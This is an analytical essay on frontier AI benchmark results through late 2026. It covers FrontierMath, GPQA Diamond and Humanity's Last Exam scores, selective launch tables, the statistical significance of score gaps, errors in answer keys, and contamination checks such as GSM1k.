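| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | | 92.6% | 63.8%, with tools | 87% | 88% | OpenAI; The Decoder |
| Sept 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | | 93.7% | 65.0%, with tools | | 87.8% | OpenAI |
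| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | 96.0% | 57.2%, with tools | | 97.6% | OpenAI |
| By Sept 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | | 95.3% | | | | OpenAI |

The FrontierMath scores from June 2026 onwards are for the corrected version of the test. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 with its standard set-up and the highest reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model thinks. The September scores are each model's best at any effort setting.

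FrontierMath scores have risen most sharply. Its problems can take expert mathematicians hours or days, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). Models solved 2% of them when the benchmark launched in late 2024. GPT-5 solved 29% of Tiers 1–3 in 2025, and Claude Fable 5 solved 87% in June 2026.

The improvement could have come from greater reliability on problems that models already solved sometimes, or from solving problems that were previously out of reach. Epoch AI's repeated runs of GPT-5 help distinguish the two. Each doubling of the number of attempts helped less than the one before, with a gain of 5.4 points from one attempt to two but only 1.5 from 16 to 32. More attempts would apparently not have taken GPT-5 far beyond 46%. Models of that period had together solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch AI estimated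 that less than 70% were within their reach.

Claude Fable 5's 87% is well above both figures. Even if it solved every problem that any earlier model had solved, about 30 points of its score must come from problems that none of them had solved, so better reliability alone can't explain the gap. Epoch AI corrected faulty questions between the two measurements, which may account for some of the difference.

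Scores on Tier 4, the hardest set of problems in FrontierMath, rose even faster, from very low to nearly perfect within a year. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in Epoch AI's standard set-up. It had also solved six in an earlier run through the ChatGPT website, and the two runs together covered eight different problems. At the beginning of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on the revised version, missing about one of its 43 problems.

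GPQA Diamond now does little to separate the models. In October 2024, Anthropic reported a score of 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about the level of human experts in the field. All six models in OpenAI's September 2026 comparison scored between 92.6% and 96.0%, a difference of about seven questions on the 198-question test.

Humanity's Last Exam remains the furthest from saturation. Phan and colleagues thought models might plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, but in April 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 still scored 46.9% without tools. The later scores of 57% to 65% aren't directly comparable because those models had tools, and a model that can look things up needs to know less.

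Reasoning models arrived at the start of this period, and their timing suggests they caused much of the rise. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 2% to between 10% and 25% in the months when these models were spreading, and the later high scores all belong to models that can write a long chain of thought. But the developers were also using better training data, more computing power and code tools, and a sequence of launch scores can't separate these causes. A better comparison would keep the model fixed and turn long thinking on and off, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet allowed.

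### Which family led, and when

Deveci and Ataman found too few shared benchmarks to rank the three families easily for the years up to mid-2025. Even within one family, the tests changed from model to model. They asked why developers don't report the same benchmarks if the purpose is to compare models. The clearest evidence of which family led therefore starts in late 2025.

Google was widely seen as ahead in November 2025. Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December, though OpenAI's Fidji Simo told reporters that the launch was not a direct result of the code red. On AIME 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 95% without tools and OpenAI's existing model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, scored 94%. That gap is less than one question, so it does not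 explain OpenAI's alarm.

By June 2026 Anthropic had the strongest claim to the lead. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company said Claude Fable 5 outscored competing models from OpenAI and Google on all benchmarks. Epoch AI's results support this for FrontierMath, where Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 by 13 points on Tier 4. However, Anthropic chose the benchmarks, so leading on all of them is less impressive than it sounds.

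In September the leading model depended on the test. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by almost ten points on FrontierMath Tier 4 but trailed it by almost eight on Humanity's Last Exam. The first gap is about four problems, and the second is around 200 questions. Tier 4 requires long mathematical work, while Humanity's Last Exam requires expert knowledge across many subjects. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-6 Astra led Gemini 3.8 Flash by 0.7 points, or roughly one question.

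Anthropic was ahead again in November. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first in its index and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 60. Claude Fable 5.2 also scored higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on HLE-Diamond, a test of reasoning and knowledge, and on the hard part of CritPt, a test of physics reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra led on Terminal-Bench-Science, which covers scientific research done with software tools.

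Ranking first is weak evidence that a model is good enough for a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but none of the six met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

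### Tests and rivals that drop out of the tables

Deveci and Ataman say developers tend to drop tests on which their models do well not only because of saturation but also because ideas about which tasks are worth testing have changed. Sometimes a harder version replaces the old test, as when MATH-500 replaced MATH.

We can check this against the tables that OpenAI published a year later with GPT-6 Astra. Only four of their 40 rows are benchmarks from Deveci and Ataman's list of 52: FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web. Two more, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and HealthBench Professional, are successors or variants of tests on the list. The tables no longer include AIME, on which GPT-5.2 got every question right nine months earlier. The pattern Deveci and Ataman described has continued, although OpenAI still reports GPQA Diamond,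 so developers don't drop every test as soon as it stops being informative.

Old tests disappear because of saturation, but a developer's interest in looking good may influence which new ones replace them. If two equally capable models each win half of 28 tests by chance, and one developer publishes only the 14 that its own model won, readers will see a model that beats its rival on every test, even though every score is accurate. Nobody has shown that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google does this, but readers can't rule it out from a launch table alone, because they don't know which tests the developer ran and left out.

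The choice of rivals has a similar effect. In the GPT-6 Astra tables, OpenAI compared its model with three Claude models but only one Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which has scores in just eight of the 40 rows. Google has no score for FrontierMath Tier 4 or Humanity's Last Exam. Readers can therefore use the tables to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, but they learn almost nothing about where Google stood in mathematics.

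Some scores are missing for innocent reasons. OpenAI left two Claude models out of several biology and chemistry tests because the models refused to answer most of the questions. It also published results that favoured Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5.1's higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam and the Intelligence Index. This is some evidence that OpenAI wasn't choosing results only to look good, since it could have left out both rows.

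### The launch tables of November 2026

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of one model, which differ in their safeguards. Anthropic measured the scores on all 14 benchmarks in the accompanying table (Vonk, *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, 2026). The largest gains over the previous version were in long, unsupervised work. The score rose from 17.9% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses the kind of tasks people hire freelancers for, and from 27.6% to 64.9% on simulated robotics. Other benchmarks cover programming, business processes, office work, cybersecurity and biology.

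Seven rows have no score for GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon. For cybersecurity and biology, the scores listed under Fable are those of Mythos 5.2, which ordinary users can't get. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, counts 15 lines of scores, including two for a test that is scored in two ways, and finds a new Claude model first on 13. Gemini 4 Carbon came first on the business-automation test, and an older Claude model came first on one of the two office-work lines.

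The models were also run at different effort settings. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's changes are good enough to go into a real software project, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at its second-highest setting, while Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% at medium. More effort didn't always help, as Claude Fable 5.2 did worse at its maximum setting than at the one below.

OpenAI's launch eight days later had a similar emphasis. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has sections on professional documents, efficient workflows and code, cybersecurity, and safety, but none devoted to mathematics or academic tests. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists some of the benchmarks OpenAI put forward, including Agents' Last Exam for multi-step professional work, Terminal-Bench-Science, the Vals Science Index for interpreting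 biological data, and Harvey LAB-AA for legal assignments.

Cost had become part of the comparison too. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points more than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost. OpenAI also said that the Claude result excludes nine tasks that used a fallback model, so the two models were not scored on exactly the same tasks.

Google's position is harder to judge from outside. It announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and at first gave access only to selected cybersecurity defenders. Franzen reports that the release was still limited on 9 November. Most developers who wanted a Gemini 4 model had to use Gemini 4 Argon instead. Anthropic's table therefore compares a model available to any paying customer with one that few people could try.

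Anthropic and OpenAI both reported FrontierCode 2.0 scores in their launches, so programming now provides some of the basis for comparison that MMLU and MATH once did. This makes the newest announcements more informative about useful work and less informative about reasoning. Merging code into a project or drafting a legal document involves reasoning, but it also takes knowledge, reliable use of tools and a sense of what the client wants. A rise from 17.9% to 41.3% on freelance tasks could come from improvement in any of these.

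### The forecast about the remaining 25 tests

In November 2025, Deveci and Ataman thought it highly plausible that models would pass many of the 25 remaining benchmarks within one or two years, the first of which is now over. They expected developers to move to newer tests when models passed these.

They name only two of the 25, ActivityNet and EgoSchema, but some of the others can be inferred. FrontierMath must have been among them, since GPT-5 solved 29% of Tiers 1–3 in one attempt. Claude Fable 5 scored above 80% on it in June 2026, seven months after the forecast. BrowseComp was very probably another, because it dates from 2025 and models had passed only three of the 18 tests from that year. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 91.5% on it, and OpenAI lists two Claude models at 87.4% and 90.8%. Humanity's Last Exam was certainly one of the 25, and no model has passed 80% on it yet. The best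 score in OpenAI's September comparison was 65.0%, even with tools.

At least one of the 25 tests has therefore been passed, and almost certainly two. That is far fewer than "many", but it counts only tests whose scores are easy to find, and developers no longer report scores for most of the others. The GPT-6 Astra tables include neither ActivityNet nor EgoSchema, so we can't tell from them whether current models would pass either test.

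New versions of benchmarks also make progress harder to measure. Terminal-Bench, a 2025 test of working through a computer's command line, had reached version 4.0 by September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on that version. If the new version is harder, a model could fail it and still pass the original. The same is true of HealthBench Professional, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4%. Counting the new versions as tests that models still fail would underestimate progress, but it would be a guess to say that models pass the originals.

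The second half of the forecast is easier to confirm. Developers have moved to newer tests, so quickly that the first half may never be fully checked. Running a current model on all 25 original benchmarks under the same conditions could settle it, and would be more informative than another year of launch tables.

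## Checking whether a difference between scores is real

Launch tables rank models whose scores differ by a few points, sometimes less than one. A lead that small could disappear if someone reran the test or corrected a few mistakes in the answer key. Readers therefore need to check whether one model really did better before asking whether it reasons better.

### The standard error of a score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. A model's score on the test will usually differ a little from its true success rate on the larger set, and the standard error is the typical size of this difference. If each answer is marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions.

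Suppose one model scores 93% and another 90% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. The standard error is √(0.93 × 0.07/198), or 1.8 points, for the first score and 2.1 points for the second. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two errors, or 2.8 points. By convention, researchers call a gap significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good models would produce one that large only about 5% of the time. Here the threshold is about 5.5 points, so the 3-point gap may well be due to chance.

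The same calculation works for the September 2026 scores that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra:

| Benchmark | Scores compared | Questions | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-6 Astra 96.0%, Claude Fable 5 92.6% | 198 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-6 Astra 97.6%, Claude Fable 5.1 87.8% | 41 | 9.8 | 5.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5.1 65.0%, GPT-6 Astra 57.2% | 2,500 | 7.8 | 1.4 |

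Only the gap on Humanity's Last Exam is clearly larger than chance would produce. On GPQA Diamond, even the best and worst of the six models in OpenAI's comparison score too close together to tell apart. The gap on Tier 4 is the largest in points but is based on very few problems. Epoch AI has published two of the 43 problems and normally reports scores on the other 41. The two percentages match 40 and 36 correct answers out of 41.

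The formula fails for a score of 100%, because it gives a standard error of zero. On a 30-question AIME test, each answer is worth 3.3 points, and a model with a true success rate of 95% would still get all 30 right about one time in five. GPT-5.2's perfect score on AIME 2025 is therefore weak evidence that it was better than Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 95%.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. MGSM repeats each of its problems in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. When Miller accounted for this using results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on MGSM rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled.

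Nobody draws test questions at random from a larger set. A reader who only wants to know how well a model answers these 198 questions can ignore the sampling of questions. The standard error matters for the claim that the model would do as well on similar questions, but it is probably too small, because different authors would write somewhat different questions.

### Comparing two models question by question

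The standard error of 2.8 points in the GPQA example is for a reader who knows only the two models' total scores. A reader who also knows which questions each model got right can compare the models more precisely, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. An unusually hard selection of questions lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels out in the gap. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula for paired results reduces the standard error from 2.8 to 2.0 points.

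The same gap in scores is stronger evidence of a difference when the two models miss many of the same questions. A score of 93% means about 14 wrong answers, and a score of 90% means about 20. If the higher-scoring model's 14 mistakes are all among the other's 20, the models differ on only six questions, and the higher-scoring model gets all six right. Two equally good models would produce a result that one-sided about 3% of the time, as often as six coin tosses all land the same way. If the models never miss the same question, they differ on 34 questions, of which the higher-scoring model gets 20 right and the other gets 14. Equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 40% of the time, so only the first case gives good evidence of a difference.

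GPT-6 Astra missed one problem on FrontierMath Tier 4. The most favourable possibility for it is that Claude Fable 5.1 missed that problem too, in which case GPT-6 Astra won all four problems on which they differed. If the two models were equally good, one or the other would win all four by chance one time in eight. OpenAI also reported each model's best score at any effort setting, which favours lucky runs. GPT-6 Astra may well be better at these problems, but this result doesn't establish it.

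Miller recommends that developers publish the paired difference and its standard error whenever they compare models. Readers can't work these out from a table of percentages.

### How much a score varies between runs

A model chooses its words partly at random, so it can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* by running nine small open models 20 times each. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points between runs, varying most on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, a 40-question competition test. They advise averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

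Changing the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, also shifted scores by up to 15 points. One model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters with different hardware, even after averaging over several runs. Small differences in how chips round numbers can change one word early in a long chain of thought, which may change everything after it.

This noise was large enough to look like progress. The developers of three models called Open-RS had reported that reinforcement learning raised their scores on competition mathematics by 10 to 15 points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the tests with ten runs, the models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for the model they were trained from. None of these differences was significant. DeepScaleR, another model trained by reinforcement learning, reached 37.0%, and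 its improvement held up across benchmarks.

The models in that study were far weaker than GPT, Claude or Gemini, and luck affects scores most when a model solves about half the problems or fewer. If a model reliably solves 29 out of 30, its score can't vary much. But larger models vary just as much on problems near the limit of their ability. GPT-5's score on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 rose by 17 points when it had 32 attempts instead of one, so it must have been inconsistent on at least a sixth of the problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of its two runs, but only four were the same.

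Repeating a test removes only part of the uncertainty. In an example where Miller spreads the questions' difficulty evenly, answering each question four times halves the variance (the square of the standard error). Even unlimited repetitions would reduce it by only two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller also warns against setting the temperature to zero to make the scores look steadier. The model may then always get right a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always get wrong one it used to get right 40% of the time. Repeated runs can no longer average out that luck.

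### A saturation index

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, used the standard error to express a benchmark's saturation as an index between 0 and 1, which they calculated for 60 text benchmarks. They presented the work at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The index takes five steps to calculate:

1. Find the gap between the highest score and the fifth highest.
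2. Replace the number of questions, n, with a smaller "effective" number, by default √n.
3. Calculate the standard error of the gap in the usual way, but with the effective number.
4. Divide the gap by its standard error to get R.
5. Calculate e^(−R²), which is 1 when there is no gap and falls towards 0 as the gap grows.

Suppose the first and fifth scores on a 198-question test are 93% and 90%. The effective number of questions is √198, or about 14, so the gap has a standard error of 10.5 points. R is then 0.29 and the index is 0.92, which Akhtar and colleagues call "very high" saturation, their label for anything from 0.9 upwards. With all 198 questions in the formula, the standard error would be 2.8 points, R would be 1.07 and the index would be 0.32, which counts as "moderate".

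They chose the square root for a practical rather than a statistical reason. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise hardly ever count as saturated. The square root makes the index more likely to rate a test as saturated. If the fifth model scored 87% instead of 90%, the gap would be twice its ordinary standard error, which is significant by the usual convention. The default index would still be 0.75, or "high", while using the full number of questions would give 0.02, or "low".

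By the default calculation, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. To check how much this depended on their choices, Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index using the full number of questions. The order of the benchmarks changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 11 of the 60 kept the same label. The index is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

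Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43% of benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The effect of age alone was modest and not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives a lower index for the same gap when there are more questions. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with open answers. Frequently cited benchmarks looked more saturated at first, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for age.

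Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can be a good sign. If a test validly measures a clearly defined task and the best models all score near the maximum, they may have mastered the task. Near-perfect scores on GSM8K could mean that models can now solve school word problems, in which case nobody should expect the test to distinguish between them. The same scores could also come from a test that is too small or too narrow to show differences that matter elsewhere.

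The index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues define a benchmark as saturated only if the top scores are close together and near the highest attainable score, and as "stagnated" if they are only close together. But they use the best score so far as their estimate of the highest attainable score, so five models all scoring 20% would also get a high index.

### Unequal settings

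A gap between two scores can be much larger than its standard error and still be weak evidence about which model is better, if the models were tested differently. In December 2023 Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, against 86.4% for GPT-4. With about 14,000 questions, the standard error of that gap is only 0.4 points. But Gemini Ultra wrote 32 chains of thought for each question, and Google took the most common answer when enough of them agreed. GPT-4 answered each question once, with five worked examples in the prompt.

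Google's technical report also compared the models under equal settings. When both used five worked examples, GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7%. When both used 32 chains of thought, Gemini Ultra led by 90.0% to 87.3%. The second method, which takes more computation, added about six points to Gemini Ultra's score and only one to GPT-4's. Neither method is the correct one, so the leading model depends on which method a reader cares about. The headline comparison used a different method for each model, which made Google's lead look larger than it was when both models used the same method.

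Computing budgets cause the same problem for reasoning models. Epoch AI raised its limit tenfold in November 2025, to one million tokens per problem, because models increasingly ran out of tokens, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. It then retested only some recent, high-scoring models. An older model's score from before the change may be low partly because the model had to stop early.

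Technical failures can also make conditions unequal. Epoch AI had trouble reaching Gemini 3 Pro through Google's servers soon after the model's release. Because of these failures, it marked three of the 48 problems in Tier 4 wrong after trying each at least ten times. Gemini 3 Pro solved nine problems, a score of 19%, and could have scored as high as 25% without the failures.

The budgets in current rankings still vary widely. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that at its maximum setting the model took 44.1 minutes per task, compared with a median of 12.9 minutes for comparable models, and cost $26.54 per task. It also wrote nearly four times as much text as the median model. Claude Fable 5.2's first place is useful to someone who wants the best result at any price, but it doesn't show that the model would win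 if every model had the same time.

Tools are the main source of confusion when comparing scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Fable 5 scored 63.8% with tools in OpenAI's comparison and 55.5% when Artificial Analysis tested it. Tools probably explain much of the difference, though other test settings may also have differed. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* says the official leaderboard concentrates on models without tools. Zoom also complains that people often mix scores on the full test with scores on only its text questions. Zoom has its own product to promote, but the complaint is reasonable because those are different tests.

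Even when one tester runs all the models, scores at different ranks can be too close to show a real difference. On Artificial Analysis' list for Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 5 took second and third place at two effort settings, with 54.9% and 54.4%. Both scores are within one standard error of Claude Fable 5's top score.

### Wrong answers in the key

Standard errors and equal settings don't correct for mistakes in a benchmark's answer key. If the listed answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly loses the point, while one that has memorised the wrong answer gets it. A model that solves every problem correctly would then score below 100%, and scores may level off there even though models are still improving.

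Gema and colleagues checked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand, 100 from each subject. They estimated that about 6.5% of the test's questions have errors, such as a wrong answer in the key, two correct options or unclear wording. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked were faulty. A model that knew every subject perfectly might therefore score only about 94%. The leading models had passed 90%, so much of their remaining shortfall may have come from errors in the test.

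A more serious problem is that some of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam are wrong. Phan and colleagues intended every question to have an unambiguous, easily verified answer. But The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools, found incorrect or misleading answers to about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions. The test's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The organisers then did their own check and put the error rate at 18%.

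The test included only questions that leading models had failed, which probably made this worse. A question with a wrong answer in the key passes that filter easily, because a model that solves it is marked wrong. A modest error rate among the submitted questions could therefore become a high one in the finished test.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts examined each question, several AI models attempted it eight times, and a second group of experts decided whether to accept it. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed corrections for questions that seemed repairable, and the researchers kept 1,143 corrected versions. The researchers could not settle the remaining 689, often because the experts disagreed or the question needed rarer expertise.

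Fewer than 73% of the questions have faults that affect scoring, because some of the corrections concern only the written explanation that comes with an answer. The eight models that Zhai and colleagues tested gained an average of 7 to 10 points overall, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong. If the whole improvement came from those questions, they would make up very roughly a quarter of the test, which is close to the other two estimates.

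Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which develops its own models, and they used models to help find suspicious questions. This could bias the corrections towards raising scores. A search for disagreements between models and the answer key will find errors in the key that lowered models' scores, but it will tend to miss errors that match the models' own wrong answers. The researchers say experts made the final decisions, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

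If about a quarter of the questions are faulty, Humanity's Last Exam is closer to saturation than a top score of 65% suggests. A model that answered every valid question correctly might not reach 80% on the original test, the score at which Deveci and Ataman count a benchmark as passed. The faulty questions lower the scores of both Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so they are less likely to explain Claude's 7.8-point lead, unless one model had learned many more of the wrong answers than the other.

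FrontierMath needed even more repairs, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted its problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After a human review, Epoch AI released a second version in June that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total.

Some of these errors affected the three families differently. In January, Epoch AI found a fault in the program that graded one Tier 4 problem. The fault had wrongly marked down GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at three effort settings, all from OpenAI, lowering each score on the 48-problem test by about two percentage points. One of the public problems was worded incorrectly, and several models had given the right answer to the problem as written.

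The revision also changes how much progress the earlier scores show. By late 2025, models had together solved 57% of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI later left 172 of the 300 problems unchanged, also 57%. The match is partly a coincidence, because models can solve some faulty problems as their authors intended and fail some sound ones. But many of the problems that looked too hard in 2025 probably had wrong answers in the key. If so, some of the rise from GPT-5's 29% to Claude Fable 5's 87% must have come from the corrections rather than from better mathematics.

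Epoch AI has since tested some older models on the corrected problems, which allows a fairer comparison. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar. The faulty answer key had therefore distorted the models' scores far more than their rankings.

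## Checking whether the model had met the questions before

Even after the checks for noise, settings and wrong answers, a gap between two models' scores can come from memory. If a model's training data included the problem about Beth's cookies and its solution, the model may have recalled the answer 6 rather than worked it out. Many benchmarks are easy to find online, and developers train their models on text from the internet, so this can happen unintentionally.

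### Copies, practice and selection

The most damaging kind of exposure is an exact copy of a question and its answer in the training data. The model can then score a point by recalling the answer instead of reasoning. Akhtar and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 and Claude filled in missing parts of real test questions with high accuracy, which is hard to do without having seen the questions.

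Developers often delete training text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark, according to Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. A paraphrase gets past this filter. If a problem about Beth's cookies becomes one about Tom's muffins, the sentences no longer match, but the answer is the same. Some developers therefore also look for text with a similar meaning. A paraphrase in the training text undermines a claim of reasoning almost as much as an exact copy does, because the model only has to recognise the problem.

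Practising on different questions of the same kind is closer to ordinary study. Students prepare for exams with past papers, and GSM8K comes with training problems for this purpose. A model that solves new word problems after such practice can solve word problems, but its score is weaker evidence of general reasoning ability. Fodor describes a study in which training models on the practice portions of reading and question-answering tests doubled their performance, while training on some benchmarks made them worse at others.

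Developers can also inflate a model's score without training it on the test questions, by building many versions and keeping the one that scores best. Suppose 20 versions each have a true success rate of 90% and make mistakes independently on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. The best of them will typically score about 94% by luck, and would fall back to about 90% on new questions. Versions of one model share many mistakes, so the real effect is probably smaller.

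All of these can make a model do better on a benchmark than on equally hard new questions. Zhang's team call this overfitting, and measuring it requires writing the new questions.

### GSM1k, a second GSM8K

Zhang's team, at the data company Scale AI, paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and then wrote original ones that needed a similar number of steps, without help from a language model. In one of the new problems, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to make $24 in total, so each share has to sell for $44.

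A second group solved the problems without seeing the answers, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. This check and a further audit reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The researchers then removed another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, because models do worse with bigger numbers. They paid the writers and checkers about $180,000, which helps explain why few benchmarks have a matching set.

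Suppose a model scores 95% on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions and 92% on 1,200 new ones. The standard errors are 0.60 and 0.78 points, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.60² + 0.78²), or about 1 point. The three-point gap is about three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. But the model may have remembered some of the old questions, or the new ones may be slightly harder, and we can't tell which from this calculation.

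In a comparison in Fodor's paper, GPT-4 scored 65% on the published physics questions in SciEval, a science test, and 26% on newly generated ones. Fodor takes the drop as a sign of extensive contamination, but gives no evidence that the two sets were equally hard.

Zhang and colleagues did check whether GSM1k was harder than GSM8K. They showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, and asked them to find the odd one out. People chose correctly 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In another check, 14 people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 from GSM8K. This suggests that GSM1k is no harder, although a speed test on 14 people could easily miss a difference in difficulty that would change scores by two or three points. The researchers also tested GPT-2, which is older than GSM8K and can't have been trained on it. Its largest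 version solved less than 1% of either set, so that comparison is not much use.

The results cover about 60 models. The table has all 12 from the three families and five others for comparison.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | −6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
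| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 75.0% | −0.9 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.8% | 89.5% | −0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 88.7% | 89.1% | +0.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 78.5% | 77.6% | −0.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 71.9% | 73.5% | +1.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 79.2% | 79.3% | +0.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | −0.5 |
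| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 89.5% | 89.0% | −0.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | +3.8 |

No GPT, Claude or Gemini model scored more than a point lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, a difference well within chance. If GSM1k were much harder, these models should have lost points too, so overfitting is the more likely reason for the drops of six to eight points in other models. Bean and colleagues say that scores dropped significantly on new problems, which is true of several smaller models but not of the leading ones.

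The result depends somewhat on the prompt. With a different set of worked examples, the April version of Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell by 3.5 points, or 2.9 standard errors. But each of the 12 models was tested with two prompts, and 24 comparisons would produce at least one fall that large by chance about one time in 20. The May version's score rose by 1.4 points with the same prompt. The April version's fall is therefore weak evidence that it was overfit.

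Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the leading models' steady scores. The developers may have filtered the training data carefully, or the models may have learned to solve such problems so well that having seen some of them made little difference. The researchers lean towards the second because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence comes from another company's models.

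The GSM1k paper also tested whether models overfitted because they had memorized GSM8K's test questions. Language models tend to assign a higher probability to text they saw in training. Models that assigned the test questions a higher probability also tended to have a larger drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd scored 7.2 points lower on GSM1k, although it gave the GSM8K questions a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with feedback on individual solution steps, which may have given it information about GSM8K's solutions without including the questions. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K questions in their training data but showed little overfitting. Finding a test question in the training data is therefore not enough to explain a high score, and a model may still have overfitted even if none are found.

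Even an overfit model may solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6.3 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K but still solved half of the GSM1k problems. The drop means its GSM8K score was too high, not that it had only memorised answers.

All these results are from 2024, before reasoning models. The researchers promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025. Once it is public, we can't be certain that new models haven't seen its questions.

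### Competitions held after a model's release

Mathematics competitions supply new problems every year. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven sources, usually within hours or days of each competition. A model released before a competition can't have trained on its problems. Competition organisers also check that the problems are original.

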